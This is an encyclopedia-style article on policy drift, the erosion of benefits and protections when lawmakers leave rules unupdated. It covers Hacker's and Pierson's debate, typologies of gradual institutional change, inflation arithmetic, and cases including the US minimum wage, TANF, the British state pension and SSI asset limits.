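# Policy drift and the erosion of protections without an explicit cut

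## What is policy drift?

Policy drift occurs when the effects of a law or programme change because circumstances change and nobody revises its text. Political scientists use the term mainly for social policy, including pensions, unemployment benefit, minimum wages and health insurance. The American political scientist Jacob Hacker developed the concept in the early 2000s while studying the US welfare state, and his work popularised the term.

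In the simplest form of policy drift, inflation erodes a fixed benefit. Suppose a legislature sets a disability benefit at 100 a month, and prices double over the following years. If nobody changes the statute, recipients still get 100 a month, but it buys only what 50 did at the start. Halving the benefit while prices held steady would have left them in the same position, but it would have required a bill, a debate and a recorded vote.

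Economists distinguish a payment's nominal value, the sum written in the law, from its real value, which is what that sum can buy. Real value is the nominal sum divided by the price level. With the starting price level set at 1, the benefit's real value has fallen from 100 to 50 because prices have doubled. To keep it at 100, the legislature would have to raise the nominal sum to 200. Revising a rule so that it keeps its original effect in new circumstances is called updating.

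Legislatures can also make updates automatic through indexation, in which a statute ties an amount to a measure of prices or wages. The amount then rises with that measure without another vote. A benefit tied to prices keeps its buying power, but it shrinks relative to workers' earnings when wages grow faster than prices.

A protection can weaken even when indexation preserves the value of every payment. If an unemployment scheme covers only full-time employees and part-time work spreads, the scheme protects a smaller share of the workforce, though it pays each claimant as much as before. Enforcement can also weaken if the number of inspectors stays the same while the population grows. Hacker was mostly interested in loss of scope, in which people come to face risks that older programmes never covered.

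### The definition

Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, defined drift as "changes in the operation or effect of policies" that happen without significant change in the policies' structure. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, redefined it as what happens when nobody updates a policy or institution to reflect changed circumstances outside it, and its outcomes shift as a result. They also required the interpretation of the rules to stay the same. This narrower concept excludes conversion, where officials or employers turn an existing rule to a new purpose, and layering, where lawmakers put new rules on top of old ones.

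The word therefore covers both an outcome and a cause, as Galvin and Hacker (2019) explained in a working-paper version of the same article. The outcome is the changed effect of a rule whose text has stayed the same, and the cause is the failure to update it. These require different kinds of evidence. The statute and a table of prices are enough to show that the invented benefit has lost half its value. Explaining why nobody raised it requires evidence about politics, since the same loss could have come about in different ways. Legislators may not have noticed, a majority may have supported raising it to 200 but spent its time on other bills, or opponents may have killed a bill to raise it every year for a decade. Galvin and Hacker count all of these as drift, but call it a deliberate mode of change only where policymakers knowingly declined to make the revision that would have prevented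 it.

To say that a programme has drifted, we have to decide what it was originally meant to do, and we cannot determine that from prices. One could object that the legislature promised 100 a month and that recipients still get 100 a month. Hacker's answer was that welfare states consist of aims as well as the means for pursuing them, so one has to judge their development against both. He conceded that one should not assume programmes ought to adjust to every new risk. His answer is convincing for a cash benefit, since hardly anyone sets up a disability payment intending it to lose value. It is less convincing for the range of people and risks a programme covers. People can dispute whether a scheme designed around a male breadwinner was meant to protect single parents from the risks they now face, and those who disagree about that will also disagree about how much drift there has been.

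Galvin and Hacker distinguish drift that contracts a programme from drift that expands it, and they place American federal disability insurance in the expanding group. Taxes can also expand through drift. If the thresholds for higher tax rates stay fixed while inflation pushes up wages, more people cross them each year and the government collects more without having voted for an increase. Retrenchment, by contrast, always means a reduction in social protection, and drift and enacted cuts are two ways it can happen.

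### Why welfare states looked safe

Hacker was arguing against the view, close to orthodox by the time he wrote, that the welfare state had largely survived attempts to cut it. The main source of this view was Paul Pierson's *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), a study of Ronald Reagan's and Margaret Thatcher's governments. Both leaders took office openly hostile to large parts of the welfare state, but Pierson concluded that they had battered it and left its main components intact. He wanted to know why, given that the trade unions and left-wing parties that had helped to build it were weak in both countries.

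Pierson (1996), in *The New Politics of the Welfare State*, argued that cutting benefits involves a different kind of politics from expanding them. Politicians who expand a programme compete to claim credit for it, while those who cut it mostly try to avoid blame. One reason is that a cut concentrates losses on relatively few people and spreads the savings over many. Suppose a million people receive the invented benefit in a country of fifty million taxpayers. Halving it saves 50 million a month, so each recipient loses 50 and each taxpayer gains 1. The recipients will notice, and they have good reason to organise and vote on the matter, but almost no taxpayer will do so for 1 a month.

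Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, makes the imbalance worse. People measure both from a reference point, usually what they already have. Pierson drew on experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and on electoral research in which voters' dislike of a candidate predicted their behaviour better than their liking did. So even a transfer that took 50 from one voter and gave 50 to another would tend to lose a government more support than it gained.

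An existing policy can also affect later politics, which is called policy feedback. For instance, a benefit can give its recipients a common interest and a reason to organise. Pierson's example was the American Association of Retired Persons, which by the late 1980s had 28 million members and a staff of 1,300. Gaps in public health cover for the elderly had allowed it to sell supplementary insurance, which gave people a private reason to join. On Pierson's account, groups like this grew up around the welfare state rather than creating it, and could defend it after the unions had lost much of their strength.

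Political institutions also affect how easily governments can make cuts, though Pierson was more cautious about this than some later scholars. A veto point is a stage in lawmaking where someone can block a proposal. The United States has many, since a bill must get through both houses of Congress and past the president, while a British government with a solid majority in Parliament faces few. Pierson thought this gave British governments a smaller advantage in making cuts than it seemed to, because a system that concentrates power also concentrates blame, and British voters know whom to punish.

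Pierson recognized that benefits can erode without an explicit cut. Among the tactics that governments use to hide cuts, he listed "decrementalism", which includes leaving a benefit alone while prices rise. He also described a subtler version, in which a benefit keeps its real value but shrinks relative to a growing economy, so that people come to rely more on private provision. He would have recognized the invented benefit as an example of erosion. However, he treated such erosion as one of several tactics available to a government intent on cutting, and one with drawbacks, because it works slowly and a later government can reverse it.

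### Hacker's reply

Hacker accepted most of this. Large enacted cuts had been rare, and he said he did not mean to refute the research showing it. But he objected that researchers looked only for changes governments had made to existing programmes and, when they found few, concluded that social protection had held up. A scholar using that method on the invented benefit would find no amendment to the law and conclude that the programme had survived. If a bill to raise the benefit to 200 had died in committee, the scholar would not count that as a loss, because the law had not changed. Hacker's real example was the failure of American health care reform in the early 1990s, which was a "nonevent" under the conventional approach.

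The veto points that protect welfare benefits from cuts can also block bills to raise them in line with prices. As long as prices rise, a stalemate favours a programme's opponents, because the benefit loses value each year without legislation. Opponents would once have had to carry a cut through every stage of lawmaking. Now they need to block an increase at only one stage, while the programme's defenders have to win at all of them. Hacker claimed that American conservatives had gained a great deal in this way without passing major reforms.

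Farrell (2005) wrote *Layering and Drift* when President George W. Bush's plan to reform Social Security, the American public pension, had run into trouble. Farrell argued that defeating the plan would not be enough for the programmes' defenders, because a programme that nobody can update grows less suited to people's needs and so harder to defend. On this view, drift can weaken the constituencies on which Pierson's argument relied.

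Hacker took the theory behind his complaint from a dispute of the 1960s. Political scientists who studied power in American cities, among them Robert Dahl in New Haven, had recorded who won contested decisions, and they tended to find that power was widely spread. In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) replied that this method could detect only one of power's two faces. People exercise the second when they sustain values and procedures that "keep certain issues out of the public domain", so that the contest never takes place. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) named this practice "nondecision-making" and described it as confining actual decisions to "safe" issues. A committee chair who never puts the benefit on the agenda exercises this kind of power. Because no legislator has to vote against disabled people, a researcher who counts votes will not detect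 it.

Hacker stretched the idea of the second face of power somewhat, since opponents of the 1990s health reform defeated it in public rather than keeping it out of public debate. Bachrach and Baratz did leave room for open versions of the second face, such as fights in Congress over whether to end debate and vote. Still, defeating a proposal is different from ensuring that nobody makes it, and drift can follow from either.

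A more serious objection to the second face also applies to drift. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), published in the same journal as the 1962 article, argued that the idea of a nondecision conflates two situations: one in which somebody covertly keeps an issue down, and one in which a society's rules and values do so without anyone directing them. In the example of the invented benefit, the statute book looks the same whether a chair buries the bill or the legislature never thinks of it. Waddan, Béland and Rocco (2015), in *Reassessing Policy Drift*, credited Hacker with upending institutional theories of public policy, but added that a concept built on inaction is hard to use in empirical work. Arithmetic can show that a benefit lost value, but showing that someone wanted it to requires evidence that a proposal was within reach and that people worked to stop it.

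Hacker called the usual account of retrenchment "only half-right". The dispute did not produce rival camps, and Pierson later wrote about drift himself, with Hacker and the political scientist Kathleen Thelen, in *Drift and conversion* (2015).

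## How does drift differ from other gradual changes to institutions?

The German sociologist Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen list drift as one of five types of gradual institutional change, and many later writers have worked from their list. In this literature, an institution is a lasting set of rules that structures how people behave, so the term covers policies such as a pension scheme as well as constitutions and electoral systems.

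In *Beyond Continuity* (2005), Streeck and Thelen brought together studies of changing institutions, including a chapter by Hacker on drift in the American welfare state. They argued that small steps can add up to a transformation without any crisis. They were challenging the habit of explaining large institutional changes by outside shocks. In such explanations, a war or depression breaks up an old order, people build a new one, and little of importance happens until the next shock. In the introduction, Streeck and Thelen complained that scholars tended to understate how much was changing in rich democracies, or to treat every change as a minor adjustment that kept the existing system going.

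*Explaining Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2010) opens with the British House of Lords as an example of gradual change. In the early nineteenth century the Lords was a hereditary chamber at the centre of British politics. The early Labour Party wanted to abolish it, but no Labour government did. A Liberal government cut its powers in 1911, a Conservative one added life peers in 1958, and Labour removed most of the hereditary peers at the end of the twentieth century. By 2006 the Lords had become a significant defender of civil liberties.

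### The five types

In displacement, new rules replace old ones. This can happen suddenly, as in a revolution, or slowly. In China and Cuba, market institutions developed in competition with state-controlled ones and expanded as more people switched to them.

Layering keeps the old rules and adds new ones beside or on top of them. Social Democrats across Europe stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions but could not stop them from adding voluntary private ones alongside. Conservatives hoped the balance would shift towards the private schemes over time.

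The standard example of drift is the US federal minimum wage, which Congress sets in dollars and does not index to inflation. It loses value as prices rise, unless Congress passes a law to raise it.

Conversion also leaves a rule's text unchanged, but people put the rule to a new use. Hacker and colleagues give the example of the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, which Congress passed to break up business trusts that acted "in restraint of trade". Corporations persuaded the federal courts that union organising also restrained trade, which let them use the law against workers.

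Exhaustion occurs when people overextend an institution until it can no longer do what it was set up to do. Christine Trampusch's chapter in *Beyond Continuity* covers one such case, early retirement in Germany. Firms and unions used early retirement to ease older workers out of their jobs, and the more workers left this way, the heavier the burden on the social insurance funds that paid for it. Scholars have used the concept of exhaustion less than the other types. Graf (2017), in *Combined modes of gradual change*, left it out because it ends in an institution's breakdown rather than its change, as Streeck and Thelen had conceded. Mahoney and Thelen also kept only the other four types.

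### Why institutions need maintenance

If rules can lose their effect without anyone repealing them, an institution's survival needs explaining as much as its collapse. Many theories treat survival as automatic. Some sociologists hold that people follow established rules out of habit, without considering alternatives. Some economists and political scientists hold that a rule lasts because nobody gains by breaking it while everyone else complies.

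Mahoney and Thelen reject both accounts. Rules distribute money and power, so some people always have a reason to contest them, and those who benefit have to keep assembling political support. For example, in a study for their book, the political scientist Dan Slater found that Suharto's long rule in Indonesia lasted because Suharto kept rebuilding his coalition with different partners. Rules also need maintenance because the people who write them cannot foresee every situation, and somebody else usually has to apply them.

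This matters more for drift than for the other types. As Hacker pointed out, defenders can use a veto to stop a repeal but not to bring a rule up to date. Mahoney and Thelen give the example of monarchies, many of which became vestiges because kings and queens failed to shore up the old arrangements as parliaments gained power.

### Telling the types apart

Mahoney and Thelen sort four types of gradual institutional change by what happens to the old rules and whether anyone introduces new ones. The dashes mark questions that hardly arise once the old rules are gone.

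| Type | Old rules removed | Old rules neglected | Old rules applied differently or to different effect | New rules added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Layering | No | No | No | Yes |
| Drift | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conversion | No | No | Yes | No |

Only neglect separates drift from conversion in the table, since people who convert a rule actively exploit its ambiguities.

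The "No" for layering in the column on changed application or effect is harder to accept. Mahoney and Thelen define layering as adding rules that change how the original ones structure behaviour, which sounds very much like a changed effect. Perhaps they mean that officials still apply the old rule exactly as before. A public pension can keep paying out on the same formula after a private scheme is introduced alongside it, even if fewer people come to rely on the public one. But then the column combines how officials apply a rule with what the rule achieves, and drift changes only the second.

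Mahoney and Thelen's main example of drift comes from Japan, where people moved to the cities after the Second World War but parliamentary seats were not reallocated to match. Suppose a rural and an urban district each have 300,000 voters and elect one member. If 100,000 voters move from the rural district to the urban one, the rural member represents 200,000 voters and the urban member 400,000, so a rural vote carries twice the weight of an urban one even though the electoral law has not changed. Mahoney and Thelen argue that the governing Liberal Democratic Party kept its dominance partly by declining to move seats to the cities.

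The Japanese case shows that drift can affect political power as well as the value of benefits. It also shows why drift can persist: the politicians who would have had to correct the district map were the ones who gained from it. Pressure to redraw districts therefore often has to come from outside the legislature, such as from a court.

### Two predictions about when drift occurs

Hacker, in a 2004 article, and Mahoney and Thelen, in a later chapter, try to predict which type of change a policy will undergo from roughly the same two variables. These are how easily people can block a change to the formal rules and how much discretion the rules leave to whoever applies them. Hacker contrasts public pensions, which "virtually run themselves" because their formulas are detailed, with American tax breaks for workplace benefits. Employers can largely decide whether to offer these benefits, which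 ones to offer, and to whom.

Hacker considers the options of someone who dislikes a policy. If the rules are loose, this opponent can often get what they want by working within them, which is conversion. If the rules are tight but the legislature is open to change, they can add a rival policy next to the old one. If the rules are tight and the legislature is stuck, Hacker expects drift, because the opponent can do neither but can still block updates to the policy.

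Mahoney and Thelen took their table, "with modifications", from a 2005 version of Hacker's. The modifications turn out to be large:

| Blocking formal change | Discretion | Hacker | Mahoney and Thelen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Low | Drift | Layering |
| Easy | High | Conversion | Drift |
| Hard | Low | Layering | Displacement |
| Hard | High | Revision | Conversion |

Hacker uses "revision" to mean openly reforming, replacing or abolishing a policy, as Congress did with cash assistance for poor families in 1996. The two schemes differ on every row, but both predict drift where change is easy to block.

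Where officials have little discretion and change is easy to block, Hacker predicts drift, while Mahoney and Thelen predict layering. The federal minimum wage is a fair test because it meets both conditions. Its rate is a dollar amount that no official or employer can reinterpret, and the many veto points in American lawmaking make an increase easy to block. Inflation has eroded the rate whenever Congress has left it alone, as Hacker would expect. Mahoney and Thelen can point to the higher minimums that many states have added, which are a form of layering. But the erosion of the federal rate is a clear case of drift, which they say is less likely where discretion is low.

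The Japanese districts raise the same difficulty. The electoral law fixed the number of seats for each district, and only the Diet, Japan's parliament, could change that number. Officials had no discretion, so Mahoney and Thelen's own example of drift seems to belong in the row they assign to layering.

Mahoney and Thelen associate drift with high discretion because they have weak enforcement in mind. Their American example is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency, which has enforced the same laws vigorously under some presidents and laxly under others. Their Kenyan example comes from Ato Onoma's study of land documents in their volume. Fraudsters sold forged papers to people who trusted the system, while politicians neglected to stop them and traded protection of property for political support. Mahoney and Thelen call such actors "parasitic"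 because they undermine a system that they need other people to keep believing in. These actors flourish where the rules are hard to change and enforcement is loose.

Much of the disagreement therefore comes from treating a whole law as having one level of discretion. Minimum wage law has at least two, because nobody can reinterpret the rate but labour inspectors can choose which employers to investigate. Hacker's table fits the rate, and Mahoney and Thelen's fits the inspections.

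Hacker expects conversion when officials have wide discretion and the legislature is stuck. Mahoney and Thelen think strong defenders can block conversion even then, because they can fight over how officials apply a rule as well as over its wording. The history of the Sherman Act favours Hacker, since corporations needed to persuade only judges, not Congress. The safety agency is a doubtful case of drift under Galvin and Hacker's stricter definition, which requires outside circumstances to change while the interpretation of the rules stays the same. When a new administration decides to enforce a law less, the change is in enforcement policy rather than in outside circumstances.

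The schemes also differ on layering. Mahoney and Thelen think it suits places with strong vetoes, because people who can protect an old rule often cannot prevent additions to it. Hacker thinks reformers need an opening in the legislature, because a new policy also has to pass. In his account, American conservatives created tax breaks for private accounts mainly after election victories, such as Reagan's in 1980 and the Republican capture of Congress in the 1990s. Both could be right about their own cases, since what matters is whether the people defending the old policy can also veto the new one.

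### Separating drift from conversion

In a 2015 chapter, Hacker, Pierson and Thelen focus on drift and conversion. They define drift as deliberately holding a rule in place while its context shifts, and conversion as redirecting a rule towards purposes beyond its original intent. Their definition of drift is narrower than Galvin and Hacker's, which also counts losses that nobody intended. Someone relying on drift to bring about change need only prevent an update, while someone attempting conversion has to win over a court, an agency or whoever else applies the rule.

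Hacker, Pierson and Thelen argue in "Drift and Conversion" that drift depends on how sensitive a rule's effects are to its context, whether its design encourages updating, and how easily opponents can block an update. The federal minimum wage is vulnerable on all three counts. Its value depends directly on prices, it isn't indexed, and opponents can stop a bill at many points in Congress. Inflation doesn't weaken the phrase "restraint of trade", by contrast, but a judge can stretch its meaning. Precise wording therefore seems to protect a rule against conversion but can leave it more exposed to drift. This conclusion is much closer to Hacker's original table of types of institutional change than to the one Thelen drew up with Mahoney.

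### Overlap and explanation

Real cases often combine more than one type of change. Hacker's "textbook example" of drift is a clause in a 1974 American law on employee benefits that exempted employers' self-financed health plans from state regulation. Companies rushed to set up such plans, partly to avoid sharing medical risks with other firms, and then only had to keep Congress from revising the clause. Blocking the revision was drift, but using an obscure exemption in a law mainly about pensions to escape health regulation looks a lot like conversion.

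Graf found a longer sequence of changes in Germany. Apprentices there traditionally divide their time between a firm and a vocational school, and employers' associations and trade unions help set national standards. In 1972 large firms including Bosch and Daimler-Benz helped create academies that combined company training with higher education. This was layering, because the apprenticeship system carried on as before. From the 1980s universities of applied science adopted the model, which Graf classes as conversion of existing degree programmes. The new courses drew able school-leavers away from apprenticeships and gave individual firms more control over what students learned. Graf argues that the old collective system began to drift as a result. This drift was at an early stage, since the courses had around 95,000 students, compared with about 1.3 million apprentices.

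Graf's study suggests a reply to the complaint that the types overlap. The types describe processes, and a single case can go through several, each setting off the next. Graf could not have described that sequence without separate terms. The reply works when a researcher can date each step and show how one led to another. It is weaker when someone gives thirty years of a policy's history a single label in retrospect.

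A more damaging criticism is that terms such as drift, layering and conversion describe change without explaining it. Béland and Powell, reviewing research on social policy, repeat Béland's earlier complaint that it is often unclear whether these terms explain anything. For example, saying that the minimum wage lost value because of drift adds little to saying that it lost value and Congress did not raise it.

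The Oxford political scientist Giovanni Capoccia also criticized the predictive tables. In *When do institutions “bite”?* (2016), he argued that discretion and vetoes capture only part of what drives gradual change, and that the tables tacitly assume powerful people are pursuing a deliberate strategy. He also thought discretion was hard to measure, except where a rule sets a precise quantity, as the minimum wage does. His larger worry was that these theories treat institutions as too easily changed. If apparent stability always comes with underlying drift or conversion, the theory cannot account for a rule that simply keeps working.

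To explain such stability, Capoccia looked at whether related laws use the same categories and at who controls the timing of reform. Postwar West Germany made the same distinction between legitimate and extremist politics in its constitution, its party law and its rules for public employment. Judges and officials, who had reputations to protect, mostly kept to that distinction, even when the vetting of civil servants caused an uproar in the 1970s. Those who control timing can delay a reform until the public loses interest in it.

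Capoccia counts successful delay as stability, but in a changing environment delay can produce drift. A government that puts off redrawing electoral districts until voters stop caring keeps the map the same but allows its effects to change. Control over timing may therefore be a better guide to drift than discretion, although Capoccia introduced it to explain why institutions stay the same.

Mahoney and Thelen had anticipated part of this criticism. They praised the 2005 list for letting scholars compare cases, but said the field had to go "beyond classification" and explain what causes each type of change. They offered their table as a set of claims for case studies to test. That reasonably answers the charge of mere description, because a claim about where drift occurs can be wrong, and the minimum wage and the Japanese districts suggest that theirs is at least incomplete. But even if the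 table correctly identified the minimum wage as a likely candidate for drift, it would not explain why Congress raised the rate in some years and left it alone in others.

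## How fast does an unindexed protection lose its value?

A fixed amount loses value faster when inflation is higher, and it loses more the longer lawmakers leave it unchanged. The loss in an ordinary year is small, but the losses compound from year to year.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a benefit pays a fixed amount B and prices rise by a proportion p each year. After t years its real value, in the prices of the year it began, is

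B / (1 + p)^t

The invented disability benefit of 100 a month would be worth 100/1.02^10, or about 82, after ten years of 2% inflation. It loses half its value when prices have doubled, so setting (1 + p)^t equal to 2 gives the number of years this takes:

t = ln 2 / ln(1 + p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the real value of a benefit of 100 at three rates of inflation.

| Yearly inflation | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years | Years to lose half |
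|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82 | 67 | 55 | 35 |
| 3% | 74 | 55 | 41 | 23 |
| 8% | 46 | 21 | 10 | 9 |

One year of 8% inflation erodes a benefit about as much as four years at 2%, so a short burst of inflation can take away a large part of its value. Restoring that value takes a larger percentage increase than the percentage lost. A benefit that has fallen by 30% needs a rise of 43%, and one that has fallen by half has to double. Lawmakers who wait longer have to defend a larger increase in public.

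A benefit indexed to prices still loses value relative to wages when real wages (wages after inflation) grow, and a similar formula gives the loss. If real wages grow by a proportion g each year, the benefit's value relative to wages after t years is 1/(1 + g)^t of its original value. With real wages growing at 1.5% a year, workers can buy 45% more after 25 years, and the benefit has lost about 31% relative to wages. An unindexed benefit also falls behind prices. With 2% inflation and the same real wage growth, it would lose about 58% relative to wages over those 25 years.

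### The federal minimum wage

The US federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since July 2009. By July 2026 it had gone 17 years without a rise, the longest such period since Congress created the minimum wage in 1938 (Fortune, 2026). The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, calculates that inflation has removed 30% of the wage's purchasing power since 2009. That loss implies average inflation of about 2.1% a year, and Congress would have to raise the wage to roughly $10.36 to restore its 2009 purchasing power.

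The loss has sometimes been much faster. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *The Minimum Wage*, the federal minimum wage lost 30% of its real value during the 1980s and another 20% between the mid-1990s and 2007. Congress has raised it 22 times since 1938, about once every four years on average, so its real value has tended to fall for several years and then jump.

Recent attempts to raise the federal minimum wage have failed. In April 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders and others reintroduced the Raise the Wage Act, which would lift the rate to at least $17 over five years. A year later Representative Delia Ramirez introduced the Living Wage for All Act, which would raise it to $25, by 2031 for large employers and by 2038 for the rest. The bill would then keep the minimum at two-thirds of the national median wage, so that it could not fall behind prices or typical pay. Hooson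 (2026), in *Map compares US states' minimum wage as changes proposed*, reported in November that no committee had held a hearing on the bill, which will expire when the current Congress ends in January. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *The new Congress can't tackle affordability without raising the minimum wage*, 2027 will mark 20 years since Congress last voted to raise the minimum wage.

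### How the price index and the base year change the answer

The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities puts the loss since 2009 at 34%, while the Economic Policy Institute puts it at 30%. The estimates probably differ because the two think tanks use different price indexes. Ben Zipperer, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, uses a "chained" index for the years from 2000 onwards. A chained index accounts for shoppers switching to things whose prices have risen less, and it usually shows lower inflation than a standard consumer price index, which tracks the cost of a basket of goods.

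The choice of price index matters more over longer periods. In *Real value of the minimum wage*, Zipperer found that the minimum wage in January 2025 was worth 41% less than at its 1968 peak, which implies a 1968 value of about $12.29 in today's money. An opinion piece in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, used the government's online inflation calculator and got $15.09, which would make the loss 52%. For much of the period before 2000, Zipperer uses series that differ from the standard index. The two methods' inflation rates differ by only around 0.4 percentage points a year, but over 57 years that adds up to nearly $3 an hour. Think tanks also disagree about how long it has been since the minimum was worth this little. The Economic Policy Institute says 77 years, while the Center for Economic and Policy Research says 70.

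The starting year affects what the comparison measures as well as the size of the loss. Starting from 1968, when the minimum wage peaked in value, gives the largest possible loss and better shows how far the wage has fallen below the most generous standard Congress ever set. But that period includes decades in which Congress did raise the rate, though by too little to keep up with inflation. Starting from 2009 is better for measuring drift, because Congress has not raised the rate since then and the whole loss comes from the failure to update it.

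The libertarian Cato Institute objects to both comparisons because most workers now live under a higher state or local minimum. It calculated that the average applicable minimum, weighted by working-age population, rose from $7.45 in 2010 to $12.13 in 2026. After inflation, that is an 8% increase, while the federal rate fell by about a third. This is a fair correction to any claim that the American wage floor as a whole has fallen. But the average obscures places like Texas, where the state minimum is still $7.25 and a Democratic legislator filed a bill in November 2026 to raise it to $15. The Cato figures measure how far states and cities have offset drift with their own rules, and some have not done so at all.

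### A grant that halved

Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) replaced the old system of federal cash assistance in 1996. The federal government pays each state a block grant, a fixed yearly sum based on what the state received in the early and mid-1990s. The basic grant totals $16.5 billion a year, and Congress has never raised it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) Block Grant* estimates that it lost 49% of its value to inflation between 1997 and 2024. The formula gives almost the same result, with a fixed sum losing half its value in 28 years at 2.5% annual inflation. The grant would have to total about $32 billion a year to regain its original value.

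Congress did not plan to leave the grant unchanged for this long. The Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) Block Grant* explains that the 1996 law fixed the amounts only until 2002. Legislators have never agreed on a full renewal, so they have extended the programme at the old amounts, most recently until December 31, 2026. TANF is an unusual case of inaction because legislators have had to keep extending the programme to stop it from lapsing, and each time they have passed up the chance to update the grant.

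The grant also isn't adjusted for population. If prices double and a state's population grows by 20%, the grant is worth 58% less per resident. But if fewer families claim assistance, the same grant provides more for each of them. The fall in the grant's value is therefore not a direct measure of what happened to poor families.

States set the cash payments, and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities found that these had lost real value in 43 states since 1996. In 30 of these states, legislators raised payments by less than inflation, and the average loss was 25%. The other 13 either never raised payments or cut them, and payments there lost nearly 53% of their value or more. So most states partly offset inflation, even though the real value of their federal grant was falling.

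### The British pension and its change of index

Britain's basic state pension fell behind wages because the government linked it to prices instead of earnings after November 1980. This was an enacted change, so it does not count as drift under Galvin and Hacker's definition. But pensioners' losses built up as they would have under a frozen benefit, and were just as hard to see at first.

Hansard (1993), the official record of debates, lists the yearly figures that ministers gave Parliament. A single pension was worth 23.2% of gross average earnings in November 1979. It fell to 22.4% by 1981, recovered to 23.1% in 1982 and was 21.4% in 1984. A pensioner who compared the pension with wages in 1982 would have concluded that the change had cost almost nothing.

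Hansard (2002) records that the single pension rose from £23.30 a week in 1979 to £75.50 by April 2002. Had it risen with average earnings, it would have been £102.60. Pensioners were therefore getting about 26% less than they would have under the old earnings link. This implies that the pension fell behind earnings by an average of 1.4% a year, close to the 1.5% in the worked example.

Estimates for later years depend heavily on how earnings are measured. The National Pensioners Convention, a campaign group, says that the pension was £97.65 in 2010 and would have been £161.30 with the earnings link, a shortfall of nearly 40%. This is hard to reconcile with the ministers' figures, because the earnings-linked pension would have had to grow by 57% in eight years. But a Financial Times chart of government data, republished as Euro2day's *Chart that tells a story . . . pensions and earnings*,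 also shows the pension falling by about two-fifths relative to average pay, from 26% in 1979 to 15.8% in 2008. The starting point is also uncertain. In Hansard (1990) the 1979 pension is 27% of the average industrial wage, because that wage was lower than average earnings as a whole. These sources allow no estimate more precise than a loss of between a quarter and two-fifths by the 2000s.

Gillian Shephard, the minister who supplied the 1990 figures, disputed that the comparison with earnings was the one that mattered, pointing out that pensioners' total incomes had grown by 23% in real terms between 1979 and 1986. This is a reasonable point about living standards, since a pensioner with a good private pension could do well while the state pension shrank relative to wages, but it applies less to pensioners who had little other income.

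Campaigners spent decades trying to restore the earnings link, as LCP's *Can the Chancellor escape his pensions triple lock* recounts, and an unpopular rise of 75p in 2000 led to a one-off rise of £5 the next year. Since 2011 governments have used the "triple lock", which raises the pension each year by the highest of earnings growth, price inflation and 2.5%. By law the increase must at least match earnings growth, according to the Pensions Policy Institute's *How will the removal of the State Pension's triple lock affect adequacy* (2018). An earnings link prevents further losses relative to wages, but it did not restore what pensioners had lost since 1980, because it starts from whatever level the pension has already reached.

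### Limits that exclude more people

In the cases so far, recipients kept their payment or wage floor, but it lost value. When lawmakers fix an eligibility limit in money, inflation can make people lose the whole payment. Supplemental Security Income (SSI) is an American programme for people with low incomes who are elderly, blind or disabled. Congress indexes its monthly payment to prices but has never indexed its asset limits, which are $2,000 for a single person and $3,000 for a married couple. The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Social Security Won't Let You Have a Nest Egg* (2025) explains that cash, bank accounts and even burial funds count towards these limits.

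The current limits took effect in 1989 under a law that Congress passed in 1984. In *SSI Asset Limit Reform*, a guide for benefit claimants, Posner (2026) estimates that the individual limit would be well above $5,000 today if it had kept pace with prices since 1989, which means it has lost more than 60% of its value. The National Academy of Social Insurance starts from 1972, when Congress created the programme, and gets about $10,000, which implies a loss of 80%. The estimates are compatible because they start from different years, and together they imply that the limit had already lost around half its original value by 1989, even with the increases Congress approved in 1984.

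As prices and wages rise, an ordinary emergency fund grows past the $2,000 limit, and people who would once have qualified no longer do. Others keep their savings below the limit to stay eligible. AARP, the association of older Americans, describes a recipient who gets a daily alert with her bank balance. When the balance gets too close to $2,000, she takes money out and spends it, whether or not she needs anything. A table of benefit payments would not show her loss, because she still receives the full amount.

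Members of both parties reintroduced the SSI Savings Penalty Elimination Act in April 2025. It would raise the limits to $10,000 and $20,000 and index them to inflation. Congress had not yet passed the bill in July 2026, when the Office of Senator Husted (2026) was still promoting it. Justice in Aging's *The SSI Resource Limit and Common Solutions* describes a broader bill, the SSI Restoration Act of 2026, which would make the same change and let recipients earn more. In the National Academy of Social Insurance's polling, two-thirds of Americans favoured limits at least this high.

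Raising the limit to $10,000 would update it for inflation since 1972, but would nearly double the real value it had in 1989. The proposal is more generous to couples from either base year, since keeping today's ratio between the individual and couple limits would give them only $15,000.

### Thresholds that catch more people

Unlike an eligibility limit, a fixed tax threshold harms the people it brings in. The higher rate of British income tax starts at £50,270. If pay and prices both rise by 3% a year, a worker who earns £45,000 will cross that threshold in the fourth year and start paying 40% on part of their income, even though their pay before tax will buy no more than it did at the start.

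In 1983 Congress decided to tax part of the Social Security benefits of people whose income exceeded $25,000, or $32,000 for couples. The tax began in 1984, according to the Social Security Administration. A 1993 law taxed a larger share of benefits for people with incomes above $34,000, or $44,000 for couples. The thresholds are not indexed to prices or wages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security*, and by 2014 the tax affected 49% of beneficiaries. Benefits rise with prices, so the yearly increase that protects retirees from inflation also pushes more of them over the thresholds.

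The Congressional Research Service (2026) calculates that retirees and other beneficiaries paid back 2.2% of all Social Security benefits as income tax in 1994, and 6.2% in 2025. The comparison starts after the 1993 law, so later changes to the thresholds cannot explain the rise, though some of it may reflect retirees' higher real incomes. The Congressional Budget Office expects the tax to total $120 billion, or 7.1% of benefits, in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Taxation of Social Security Benefits for Disabled Beneficiaries Aged 25 to 59*. The tax in effect reduces benefits, and the reduction grows every year without any change to the benefit formula.

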